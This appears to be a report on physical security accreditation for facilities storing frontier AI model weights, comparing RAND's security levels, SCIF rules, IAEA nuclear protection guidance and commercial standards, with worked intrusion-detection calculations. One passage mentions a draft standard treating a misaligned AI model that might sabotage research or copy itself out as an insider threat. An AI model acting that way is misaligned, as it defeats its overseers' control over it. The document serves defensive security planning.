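# Physical security accreditation for facilities holding frontier AI model weights

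## What is being protected, and the three bodies of rules

Physical security accreditation is a formal decision that a building or room may hold a particular kind of protected asset. The authority responsible for the asset makes the decision, usually after an inspection, and can withdraw it. The United States accredits the rooms where its intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material, and states license nuclear sites partly on how well the sites guard what they hold. Commercial data centers work under a looser arrangement in which private auditors check them against mostly voluntary standards and customers decide whether the result is good enough. Frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, are mostly kept in commercial data centers. Whether these buildings are secure enough depends first on what a thief would take from them.

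### Weights, checkpoints and where they sit

A trained AI model is physically a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, a much smaller description of the model's structure, can run the model on suitable hardware.

In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) gives estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The sums have since grown, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) reports development costs in the billions of dollars. A thief avoids the development cost and also escapes the developer's monitoring, which runs on the developer's servers and is not part of the stolen file. The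 owner cannot recall a copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

In 2024, RAND estimated that the largest models took up a terabyte or more and expected them to grow. A model's size is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes, so a model with a trillion weights occupies two terabytes at sixteen bits per weight and half a terabyte at four bits. RAND advises defenders to plan for the four-bit size, since models compressed that far still work decently.

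A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and the training state, saved regularly so that a run can resume after a crash. It is larger than the weights alone because common training methods store three four-byte values for every weight: a high-precision copy and two running averages of past adjustments. For a trillion-weight model, that comes to about twelve terabytes. A thief who only wants to run the model can discard most of it.

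According to RAND, the size of the weight files helps the defender, because terabytes moving over a network are easier to notice and block. That advantage disappears once someone has physical access, because memory cards the size of a fingernail have been able to hold a terabyte since 2019.

A training cluster joins thousands of accelerator chips to shared storage over a fast internal network, and the weights are in several parts of it at once:

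- **Storage** holds the checkpoints, often many from one run. Here a whole model exists in one place even with the power off. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless, provided the thief does not get the keys too.
- **Accelerator memory** holds the weights during computation, normally unencrypted. An Nvidia H100, a common chip of the 2023 generation, has 80 gigabytes, so the two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them. Someone who pulls out one chip gets a fragment, and the memory soon loses its contents without power.
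- **The internal network** carries pieces of the model between chips, since many training set-ups split the weights up and reassemble them layer by layer as the work requires. It also carries each checkpoint to storage.
- **Backups and working copies** extend the problem to other buildings. A second site may keep checkpoints in case of fire, and every site that serves customers needs the finished weights.

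Some newer hardware supports confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while the chip processes it. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly favoured it, but the versions for AI chips that RAND examined in 2024 gave no protection against physical attacks, so facilities still had to keep attackers away from the machines. RAND also distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public service, and installation at another organisation. Physical security at the training site does not protect copies in the other four settings.

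### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind each operation. Each class has a matching security level. The classes describe operations and only loosely describe actors, because the same state can mount a routine operation against one target and a far larger one against another.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Typical attackers |
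|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals, capable groups with a low-priority target |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year |
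| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

RAND makes a weaker claim for its highest security level, SL5, than for its lowest, SL1. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

To decide which countermeasures belong at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights. The experts helped score how feasible each method is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A countermeasure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack, meaning they score above 1. Seven of the 38 methods involve unauthorised physical access, ranging from a planted device to an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND's references include a 2007 news report of a real armed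 break-in, in which masked thieves stormed a Chicago colocation center, a building where several companies rent space for their servers.

An ordinary cloud provider's data centre already meets RAND's guarding requirement for SL2. At SL3, every path from public space to the machines must have at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints at all hours. The AI company or a high-end security firm must run the guarding, which RAND does not allow them to leave to the building's owner. Guards must search the premises for intruders frequently, perhaps hourly, and for unauthorised devices perhaps monthly. Machines that store weights must not be shared with other organisations, and testers must try to get past the physical defences.

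At SL4, physical security starts to differ from commercial practice. Guards and electronic systems cover every route in, so that no one person, or two acting together, can reach the weights without someone else's approval. A paper logbook and a digital system both record each entry. Phones, laptops and memory sticks are not allowed in the area. The machines need a room free of untrusted equipment, out of view of any window and away from thin walls shared with outsiders. Technicians remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi modules and seal USB ports with epoxy. Low-capacity cables can limit total output per year to a small share of the weights' size (RAND suggests 5 percent, but says the figure needs more research).

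At SL5, multiple armed guards are present at all times, and nobody works with the system alone, whatever their clearance or seniority. Inspectors check the devices about once a week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence and refers to the government's technical specifications for rooms that hold such material, but adds that government accreditation "is not necessary". In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force has since tried to turn the level into detailed requirements in a 2026 draft standard.

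The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On the upper levels, their views ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed far more about physical access, supply chains and human spies than about conventional hacking, which makes the lists harder to use when designing a building. It seems reasonable to treat the SL4 and SL5 measures as informed judgement. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it provides no certificate to support a lab's claim to have reached SL3.

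### Where the leading labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at level three of RAND's scale or just below it. According to ynet, this means the companies can cope with routine attacks but remain exposed to advanced espionage by well-resourced states, including China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen thinks that to improve, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow model development.

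The public evidence for the rating is thin. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to two unnamed people and reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise grade, but it matters less for the larger point. According to both Mehta and Faisal, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its safeguards were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel techniques. The disagreement is about how close the company is to SL3, and nobody in these accounts suggests that either lab has reached SL4.

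A single grade is also a poor measure of a building's security because it covers digital and physical routes together. A lab with excellent guards and careless software practice could score the same as one with poor guards and careful software practice. Labs are making some preparations for state attackers. Constantin (2026) reported in November that they were recruiting from American intelligence agencies (*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

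### Three bodies of rules

If RAND's scale comes with no approval procedure, the obvious place to look for one is in fields that already have them. Three terms need separating first. *Accreditation* here means that a responsible authority formally decides that a particular site may hold a particular kind of protected asset. *Certification* is a commercial auditor's statement that an organisation meets a standard. *Attestation* is an auditor's statement that the controls an organisation describes exist and work. The auditor in the last two cases answers for the quality of the audit, while an accrediting authority also answers for the decision to put the asset there. (Auditors themselves use "accreditation" in another sense, for the official recognition of certification bodies. A data center's "accredited certificate" is still a certificate.)

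The US Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 705 (**ICD 705**) in 2010. It governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms and buildings used for the most closely held intelligence. It aims to keep outsiders from entering, listening in or otherwise extracting information, and its rules are uniform so that one agency can accept a room another has approved. Two standards support it: ICS 705-1 on physical and technical security, and ICS 705-2 on accreditation and shared use. A technical specification covers construction details, including walls, doors and ducts. The directive binds the intelligence agencies directly and private companies through their classified contracts. An AI lab that stores only its own commercial weights does not have to follow it. Such a lab can copy the construction rules, as RAND proposes for SL5, but a room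 becomes a SCIF only if a government official accredits it.

**INFCIRC/225** contains the International Atomic Energy Agency's recommendations on the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities. The current text, Revision 5, dates from 2011. It covers theft of material and sabotage that could release radiation, and it recommends stronger protection where the potential harm is greater. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, for example, fall into the strictest category for theft. Each state bases its requirements on a threat assessment. For the most dangerous material, this takes the form of a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. The recommendations become legally binding only when a state writes them into national law or licence conditions, or when a supplier country makes them a term of a nuclear trade agreement. One difference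 from AI applies throughout the comparison, which is that a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place. Stealing plutonium removes it from the site, so an inventory can reveal the loss and the authorities can try to recover the material.

**Commercial practice** has no single rulebook. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, an organisation assesses its own risks, selects suitable controls, including physical ones, and can then seek certification. SOC 2 is an American accounting firm's attestation report on a service provider's controls, either at one date or over a period of months. TIA-942, from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, and EN 50600, a European series, cover the data center as a building (power, cooling, cabling and physical security), in large part to keep the servers running. All four are voluntary unless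 a customer, contract or regulator requires them.

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One family of controls covers physical and environmental protection, including entry permissions, visitor records and emergency power. US federal agencies must draw on the catalogue for their information systems. Cloud companies that sell to those agencies meet it through FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. Use is voluntary for other private firms.

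RAND's scale shows roughly how much protection these rules provide. SL3 requires the measures in a related NIST document, SP 800-171, SL4 requires controls comparable to FedRAMP's High tier, and SL5 requires intelligence-grade protection. RAND adds its own requirements at every level, so even a data center that met the strictest commercial cloud rules would satisfy only part of SL4.

### The gaps in commercial standards

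*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, examines where existing standards do not fit AI training sites. The standards it compares include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and AI Risk Management Framework, along with ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its main finding is that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. According to the analysis, many of their controls still apply, but operators must either treat an AI cluster like any other data center or improvise.

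The analysis identifies six gaps. Only one carries the label "physical", though most of the others have consequences for the building:

- **Traffic.** Conventional defences inspect data entering and leaving a site. In a training cluster the enormous flows are internal, between chips, where inspection points may not exist.
- **Management systems.** Small controllers on each server let staff restart and reprogram machines remotely. Someone who captures the network that links them can spread through the cluster.
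- **Hardware and suppliers.** Accelerators, network cards and switches all run their own embedded software, and buyers have little leverage over the few firms that make them.
- **Checkpoints.** A checkpoint is at once the means of recovering a failed run and a portable copy of the model. Existing standards do not sufficiently cover its integrity or who may reach it.
- **Detection and response.** Monitoring tools built for office networks may not keep up with a cluster's data rates, and halting a run to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
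- **Physical security and emanations.** State attackers make the building and its industrial control equipment worth attacking. Outside classified settings, standards rarely call for enough protection against the stray signals that equipment gives off.

The checkpoint gap is probably the most important one for physical protection. If a standard does not recognise checkpoints as critical assets, an auditor has no particular reason to ask who can enter the room with the storage racks, or what happens to a failed drive. FAI recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. Until a dedicated standard exists, it would also start from NIST's control set for high-impact systems and write an "overlay", a supplement that adapts each control to AI clusters.

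That route has the practical advantage of using rules that auditors already know. But the analysis covers only training data centers with one owner and one tenant. Many labs rent capacity from cloud companies, whose technicians can physically handle the machines but are not authorised to access the weights. Sites that serve finished models to customers also hold weights that are just as worth stealing.

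## Setting the threat and dividing the site into zones

Physical protection starts with deciding which attackers a site must stop and how much harm would follow if they succeeded. These decisions determine how many boundaries the site needs and what belongs inside each. Governments make them for nuclear sites and for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence, but AI labs mostly make them alone. *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a growing collection of American rules on investment, data protection, export control and supply chains, but no single framework for data centers.

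### Threats and categories at nuclear sites

A design basis threat is the state's description of the attackers a nuclear site must defeat. It covers their number, weapons, tools, skills and tactics, and any help from insiders. The IAEA recommends one for Category I material, which requires the strictest protection against theft, and for plants where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences. For other material and plants, a state can use a broader threat assessment.

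The operator then designs barriers, alarms and guarding to defeat the attackers in the description, and the regulator judges the site against the same description. This only works if the description is specific. If it specifies six attackers with explosives and an accomplice on the night shift, a designer can calculate, for example, how long a door must hold and how soon guards must arrive, which is not possible with a phrase like "sophisticated adversaries". The description also limits what the operator is responsible for. A power company does not have to defeat a foreign army, which remains the state's job.

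The strength of protection also rises with the potential harm, a principle called the graded approach. For theft, the IAEA sorts material into three categories by type and amount. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same thresholds in its export rules, in NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*:

| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Under 2 kg, over 500 g | 500 g or less, over 15 g |
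| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Under 2 kg, over 500 g | 500 g or less, over 15 g |
| Uranium with 20% uranium-235 or more | 5 kg or more | Under 5 kg, over 1 kg | 1 kg or less, over 15 g |
| Uranium with 10% to under 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Under 10 kg, over 1 kg |
| Uranium above natural level, under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The thresholds roughly track how close the material would bring someone to a nuclear explosive. Fresh uranium below 10 percent enrichment stays below Category II in any quantity, because a thief would still have to enrich it further.

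Some spent fuel is so radioactive that the danger of handling it partly protects it, and a state may guard it one category below what its content would suggest. This "self-protection" may not deter an attacker who is willing to die. The changing terrorist threat had raised concerns about the idea by the early 2000s, according to IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), the agency's plan for the next revision of INFCIRC/225.

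The category of nuclear material determines which area it must be kept in. The outermost boundary encloses a limited access area, which is enough for Category III material. Category II material must be in a protected area, which lies within the limited access area and has its own physical barrier. Category I material goes into an inner area within the protected area. Vital areas are also within the protected area, but their purpose is to protect against sabotage. They contain equipment or material whose destruction could lead to a serious release of radiation, so a pump room can be a vital area even if it holds nothing worth stealing.

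### How much to leave to each state

The state writes the design basis threat and so decides how demanding it is. A government short of money can describe weak attackers, and a site that could stop only those attackers would then comply.

Bunn, Holgate and colleagues, in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, accept that Revision 5 was a large improvement, as the first version to recommend protection against insiders and regular force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack tests the guards. But they think it puts too little weight on monitoring threats continuously, telling operators about changes and checking how they respond. They want every state's threat statement to cover all the capabilities and tactics that attackers have shown in that country or nearby, along with plausible ones that nobody has yet used. This would limit national discretion by setting a minimum.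 They also distinguish changes of degree, such as more intruders with better weapons, from changes of kind, such as drones, which may need a different defence altogether.

*Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, makes a similar case. Nickolas Roth worked on both papers, so they are not independent. NTI warns that without enough detail the recommendations risk looking "aspirational rather than practical". It notes that insiders took part in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known, and wants Revision 6 to recommend formal programmes against insider threats. It also argues that planners must consider more than terrorists now that states attack energy infrastructure, although this lies outside the IAEA's traditional role.

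There are legal and practical reasons to leave more to states. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, points out that nuclear security is a national responsibility. Some regulators prescribe measures, while others set a result and let the operator decide how to achieve it. Many say they follow the spirit of INFCIRC/225 but not its exact wording. Every member state must also agree to a revision, and Lackner expects an ambitious one to take longer to be incorporated into national rules, perhaps so long that the next revision comes out first. Lackner recommends mentioning new technologies only in broad terms because the text has to last at least ten years.

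Like the other camp, NTI wants technical methods kept in lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update faster. They still disagree about how firmly the main text should state the results that every country must achieve. Bunn and colleagues seem to have the better argument on this point, since weak security in one country can harm people in others who had no say in it. The same problem arises when a lab sets its own threat, because the lab pays for the guards while much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people.

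The revision is moving slowly. The IAEA began its review in 2019 and consulted more than 100 participants from over 60 states, who concluded that the text needed only limited changes. It plans to finish drafting by February 2027, ask member states for comments from July to October that year, and aims to publish in the second quarter of 2029. WNTI's *Chairs Report IAEA NSGC 27* listed the revision as at the drafting step in 2025, with a technical meeting due that October. If the schedule holds, Revision 5 will have been in force for 18 years when its replacement is published. An AI lab that copied Revision 5 today would be using a 2011 text that, as Lackner notes, mentions cyber attacks in only two places.

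### Risk assessment for SCIFs and commercial sites

For SCIFs, the government decides the value of the asset before anyone assesses the building. Once an agency has classed information as compartmented intelligence, even a single page of it needs an accredited room.

Planners then adjust the building's security to the assessed risk. ICS 705-1, *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), calls this analytical risk management. Planners compare threats with vulnerabilities and add security until the remaining risk is acceptable, at an acceptable cost. The accrediting official, who makes the formal decision on the site, must ensure that they do this during planning, design and construction. The timing matters because some measures, such as shielding against radio signals,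 cost far more to add afterwards.

Much of the adjustment happens through "security in depth", meaning layers around or inside the facility that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they enter the SCIF. A typical example is a guarded military base around the building. A site needs at least one recognised layer to qualify. Inside the United States, it may then use less demanding construction and allow a longer response to alarms. Abroad, security in depth is mandatory and does not relax these requirements. The State Department's city-by-city technical threat ratings determine how strong the construction must be.

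An AI campus on a large fenced plot could plausibly earn the same relief, but a rented hall in a city building probably could not. The relief makes sense only when the threat is outsiders, because an employee with a valid badge passes through the outer layers without setting off an alarm. A lab that fears insiders should therefore be reluctant to accept thinner walls in exchange for a longer perimeter fence.

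Commercial data center operators assess their own risks and, under EN 50600, use that analysis to assign protection classes to parts of the site. Class 1 covers public or semi-public space. Class 2 is open to all authorised staff and visitors, Class 3 only to specified people, and Class 4 only to specified employees with an identified need to be there. Anyone else needs an escort in Classes 3 and 4.

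On a floor plan, a data center's zones look much like those of a nuclear site, with each area inside a less restricted one. At a nuclear site, two kilograms of plutonium belong in an inner area whatever the operator thinks of the risk. A data center operator can choose a room's class based on downtime, contracts and insurance, and is not required to consider the harm a stolen model would do to outsiders.

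### Red Zones, Black Zones and Weight Enclaves

The SL5 Task Force's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a shared threat for AI labs. Its threat model is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure. The main intended user is a lab close to automating AI research. The draft also treats a misaligned AI model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a kind of insider, but it does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

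These figures are incomplete as a design basis threat. They cover the size of the whole operation, but not how many armed people might reach the fence, what tools they would carry or how many employees they might have recruited, so a guard force could not design an exercise from them. A private group may not be able to supply these details, because governments hold much of the relevant intelligence.

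Network access determines how the site is divided into zones. A Red Zone is a hardened area built to SCIF construction standards, and every system with network access to protected information must be inside one. Protected information includes research secrets and the weights of "covered models", which are models that pass a capability threshold set by the lab. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information. One building can contain both kinds of zone, and a lab can have Red Zones in several cities. For example, a research office in San Francisco needs a Red Zone if it connects to the protected network.

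Inside the protected network, a Weight Enclave holds the systems that handle covered weights directly, which are used to train, run and fine-tune models and to study their internal workings. Only tested and signed code may run there, and staff may not write and run code interactively. AI models carry out experiments elsewhere in the Red Zone, in confined environments. The enclave resembles the inner area within a nuclear site's protected area, except that software rules form part of its boundary.

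Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility. If a transfer between enclaves exceeds the limit on outgoing data, staff must carry the data on encrypted physical media. This is manageable for backups, since the twelve-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model fits on one large hard drive. It is a much bigger problem for training across several sites, where the chips must exchange updates frequently. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under the rule. They suggest, as a speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which sites synchronise once a day by courier. They also leave open whether any long-distance link can be secure enough against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

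The draft does not specify whether a Weight Enclave needs separate racks, a separate room or a separate building. Separate racks are the cheapest option, but technicians servicing neighbouring equipment would work within arm's reach of the weights. A separate room adds a wall and a controlled door, and a separate building also allows separate entrances and utilities. The choice matters less for a large training cluster, which may fill a building by itself, than for the smaller systems on which researchers study or run a finished model. The Task Force has also not decided how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

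### Grading five assets at a notional lab

Theft and sabotage need separate grades, as they have at nuclear sites. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper by the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects states such as China and Russia to be interested in both. Suppose a lab trains one covered model at one site and keeps a backup elsewhere. Harm is "severe" if the lab permanently loses control of the model's capabilities or loses the model itself, "serious" if the lab loses months of work or a rival gets major help, and "slight" otherwise.

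| Asset | Harm from theft | Harm from sabotage | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Severe: the thief can run the model and nobody can recall it | Serious: hidden changes could affect every user, though backups limit the harm from deletion | Weight Enclave |
| Checkpoints | Severe for late ones, which nearly match the final model | Serious: losing them all wastes the training run | Weight Enclave, with backups in a second enclave |
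| Encryption keys | Severe if the thief also has the encrypted files | Severe: without the keys, every encrypted copy is unreadable | Separate locked room in the Red Zone |
| Research code | Serious: it helps a rival build a comparable model | Serious: a planted flaw could reach the training run | Red Zone, outside the enclave |
| Cooling controls | Slight | Serious: a long shutdown stops the cluster | Black Zone, with the protection of a vital area |

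The grades are debatable, but they show some problems that a single ranking would hide. Keys take up almost no space, yet they are the only asset graded severe in both columns. They also need their own room, because a thief who finds them with the encrypted drives can decrypt the drives. Early checkpoints are worth less than late ones, but a lab would have to sort them reliably to benefit from the difference, and protecting them all alike is probably simpler.

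Research code is in the wider Red Zone because researchers change it all day, and interactive coding is banned in the enclave. Code can still enter the enclave after testing and signing.

Cooling controls fit the SL5 zones least well. If they have no network path to the weights, the definition puts them in a Black Zone with rooms that are unlikely targets. Moving them into the Red Zone would bring cooling contractors closer to the protected systems. The nuclear concept of a vital area fits better because it would give the controls strong protection against sabotage even though they have no connection to the weights.

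Backups create another conflict, because each extra copy of the weights or keys protects against sabotage but gives thieves another target. Nuclear operators do not face this choice, since they cannot copy plutonium. A lab has to decide how many copies are enough and protect every one to the same standard.

### Do quantity thresholds have an equivalent?

A thief who steals one copy of the weights has the whole model, whether the lab holds one copy or fifty. The number of copies therefore does not work as a threshold, although a lab with more copies has more doors to guard. The SCIF rule fits better because it requires full protection for any amount.

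For model weights, the nearest equivalent to mass is a fraction of one model. A single H100 chip holds at most 4 percent of a two-terabyte model, too little to run it. But fragments from repeated thefts add up, and someone with most of a model might be able to train replacements for the missing parts for less than it would cost to start again. A threshold based on fractions could justify lighter rules for a single failed component, but not a weaker wall around a storage rack that holds complete checkpoints. Fractions are more useful at the network boundary, where a cap can limit how much data leaves.

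Type of material carries over to model weights better than amount. The capability threshold for covered models separates those that need the strictest protection from those that do not, much as enrichment levels do in the nuclear table. But each lab sets its own threshold, so the worry that Bunn and colleagues have about states applies even more strongly to labs. A company under commercial pressure could set the threshold just above its current model. Having an outside body set it would remove that temptation.

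The category assigned to weights could also depend on their age. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, while a leading model may have little left to offer a rival state once that state's own labs have built a better one. A lab could reasonably move old weights to a lower category after a review. The review would have to cover misuse as well as the model's value to rival states, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear.

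Encryption is the closest parallel to the radiation that protects spent fuel from theft. An encrypted drive might travel under lighter guard than a readable one if the keys go by another route. As with radiation, whether a lighter guard is reasonable depends on the attacker. It is reasonable against a criminal who steals a van, but much less so against a state that may also have an agent among the people who hold the keys.

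### Neighbours and host countries

A good floor plan may not help much if other tenants in the building are hostile. Customers of a colocation center share electricity, cooling and network connections. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Feldman and Shah, 2026) warns that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same buildings. An attacker there could walk in, plant a spying device nearby or tamper with hardware, without needing a complicated hack.

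Security in depth offers less protection in a shared building, because the neighbouring tenant's staff have passes for the fence, reception desk and guarded lobby that normally count as layers. If one of them is the attacker, the first real barrier is the wall or cage around the lab's own equipment. RAND's requirements only partly deal with this problem, because even the SL4 advice to avoid thin shared walls implies that outsiders may still be next door. A lab that wants protection against states would do better to take the whole building, with enough land around it to keep others at a distance.

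The US government can sometimes force out a neighbour it considers a security risk. In 2024, according to Feldman and Shah, officials shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because they feared surveillance. In that case, the protected site was military and the data center was the suspected threat. A lab that suspects a neighbour has to rely on its lease, buy the land or persuade the government to step in.

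Sites abroad face additional threats that the operator cannot eliminate through design. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes damaged the structures and interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Brookings is also concerned about the leverage a host country gains once a lab depends on buildings it cannot easily move, and about the country's law, which may allow its government to demand data or changes to operations. Guards offer little protection against a lawful order from the host government.

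Brookings suggests asking which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. This applies the graded approach to geography. Training depends little on location, so it can stay at home. Serving customers works better from nearby, but it requires the final weights, which have the highest grade for theft. A company could therefore train its model in a well-protected American building and still send complete copies to much more exposed sites.

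The SCIF rules for overseas sites are one possible model. Weights on a running AI cluster have to be readable in the chips' memory, so the closest match is "open storage", where protected material stays accessible in the room instead of in a locked container. In low- and medium-threat areas abroad, ODNI allows open storage only if the SCIF operates around the clock or cleared Americans staff the host building 24 hours a day. In high-threat areas, a senior official must certify that open storage is essential to the mission and approve each case. An AI lab could adopt the same rule by keeping its own vetted staff on site at all times and requiring a named executive to approve each country before any covered weights go there.

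## Barriers, alarms and guards

Walls, fences and locks slow intruders down, but someone with enough time and the right tools can get through nearly all of them. A site therefore also needs sensors that raise an alarm and people who respond to it. Nuclear security engineers have a standard way of calculating whether these parts work together, which is also useful for data centers because it shows where an extra wall or a faster guard would improve security.

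### Timely detection

An alarm helps only if the obstacles still ahead of the intruder take longer to overcome than the guards take to arrive. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), a training text from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls this timely detection. Suppose guards need five minutes to reach a storage room. If a fence sensor goes off while the intruder still has ten minutes of climbing and cutting to do, the guards arrive five minutes before the intruder can finish. If the first alarm comes from the last door, 30 seconds from the racks, the guards arrive four and a half minutes too late.

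The "critical detection point" is the last sensor on an intruder's route that still gives guards enough time to prevent the theft. Sensors beyond it detect the intruder too late. Obstacles before the first sensor do not help either, because no guards are on the way yet.

The probability of interruption is the chance that guards reach the intruder before the job is done. It is a sum over the detection points on a route:

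P(interruption) = Σ [P(first detection at point *i*) × P(guards arrive in time after point *i*)]

The first detection happens at a given point only if every earlier sensor missed the intruder. Its probability is therefore that point's own detection probability multiplied by the chance of a miss at each earlier point. The guards must also stop the intruder once they arrive, which engineers call neutralisation:

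P(effectiveness) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

Intruders can choose their route, so Matter rates a whole site by its weakest route. A site that scores 0.9 at the main entrance and 0.4 at the loading dock scores 0.4 overall. The arithmetic is simple enough for a hand-held programmable calculator, and *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), an early Sandia paper on the method, offered a version for one.

IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, guidance published in July 2025, calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probability that a sensor reacts by the probability that someone correctly works out why. A fence sensor that reacts to 90 percent of climbers has a detection probability of 0.6 if the operator dismisses a third of the real alarms as wind or animals. The operator's message must then reach the guards, and *EASI Model*, a textbook appendix,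 includes the probability of this as a separate factor.

### A worked example

A hypothetical data center has three detection points. Every alarm reaches the guards, who arrive 180 seconds later. The owner is considering a stronger inner wall between the building door and the cage around the storage racks. The wall would delay an intruder by another 60 seconds.

| Detection point | Detection probability | Probability of first detection here | Delay remaining now | Delay remaining with new wall |
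|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 240 s | 300 s |
| Building door | 0.8 | 0.4 | 150 s | 210 s |
| Cage | 0.9 | 0.09 | 60 s | 60 s |

At present only the fence sensor gives the guards more than 180 seconds to respond, so the probability of interruption is 0.5. The chance that at least one sensor detects the intruder is 0.99, but in about half of all attempts the first alarm comes too late. With the new wall, the door alarm gives the guards 210 seconds, which raises the probability of interruption to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

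Adding the same 60 seconds of delay between the fence and the door would not help, because the guards would still have only 150 seconds after the door alarm. A perfect sensor on the cage would not help either. Cutting the response time to 140 seconds would work as well as adding the wall. If guards who arrive in time win 80 percent of confrontations, the site's effectiveness on this route is 0.4 without the wall and 0.72 with it.

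These results assume that delays and response times are exact. According to Matter, the full EASI software lets them vary around an average. If both have a standard deviation of 30 percent, the probability of interruption with the new wall is about 0.69, because with a margin of only 30 seconds the guards will arrive too late fairly often. The probability for the original design stays at about 0.51, so the wall brings less than half the improvement found in the simple calculation. A designer should therefore aim for a comfortable margin at the critical detection point.

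The calculation also treats the sensors as independent, but a cyber attack can defeat them all at once. The IAEA guidance recommends analysing such "blended" attacks, in which someone silences the alarms or falsifies the camera images before a break-in. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of disabling the whole alarm system in advance, the improved site's 0.9 falls to 0.72. Extra walls, or extra sensors on the same system, could not raise it above 0.8.

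Multiplying separately estimated probabilities of interruption and neutralisation has a further weakness, because guards who arrive one at a time may interrupt an attack and still lose the fight. The U.S. Department of Energy has presented a version of the formula in which both probabilities can differ at each detection point. Matter describes calculating effectiveness directly from a simple route model as "now-discredited", although the course still taught it for lack of time. It is better to turn the route into a detailed attack plan and simulate it.

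An AI lab could use the method today, but it would need its own measurements. Sandia's software comes with typical delay times for common barriers, but Matter warns that only values from the actual site give accurate results. A lab would need to measure how long it takes to cut open a server cage, remove a drive or attach a device to a running machine.

### SCIF walls, doors and alarms

The SCIF rules specify walls and response times directly, so a builder can follow them without calculating probabilities. The current text is version 1.5.1 of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). According to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an article from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, this version still applies after a memo of 4 May 2026 withdrew a planning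 requirement for upgrades. A revision is coming, and rooms that are already accredited may have to meet it.

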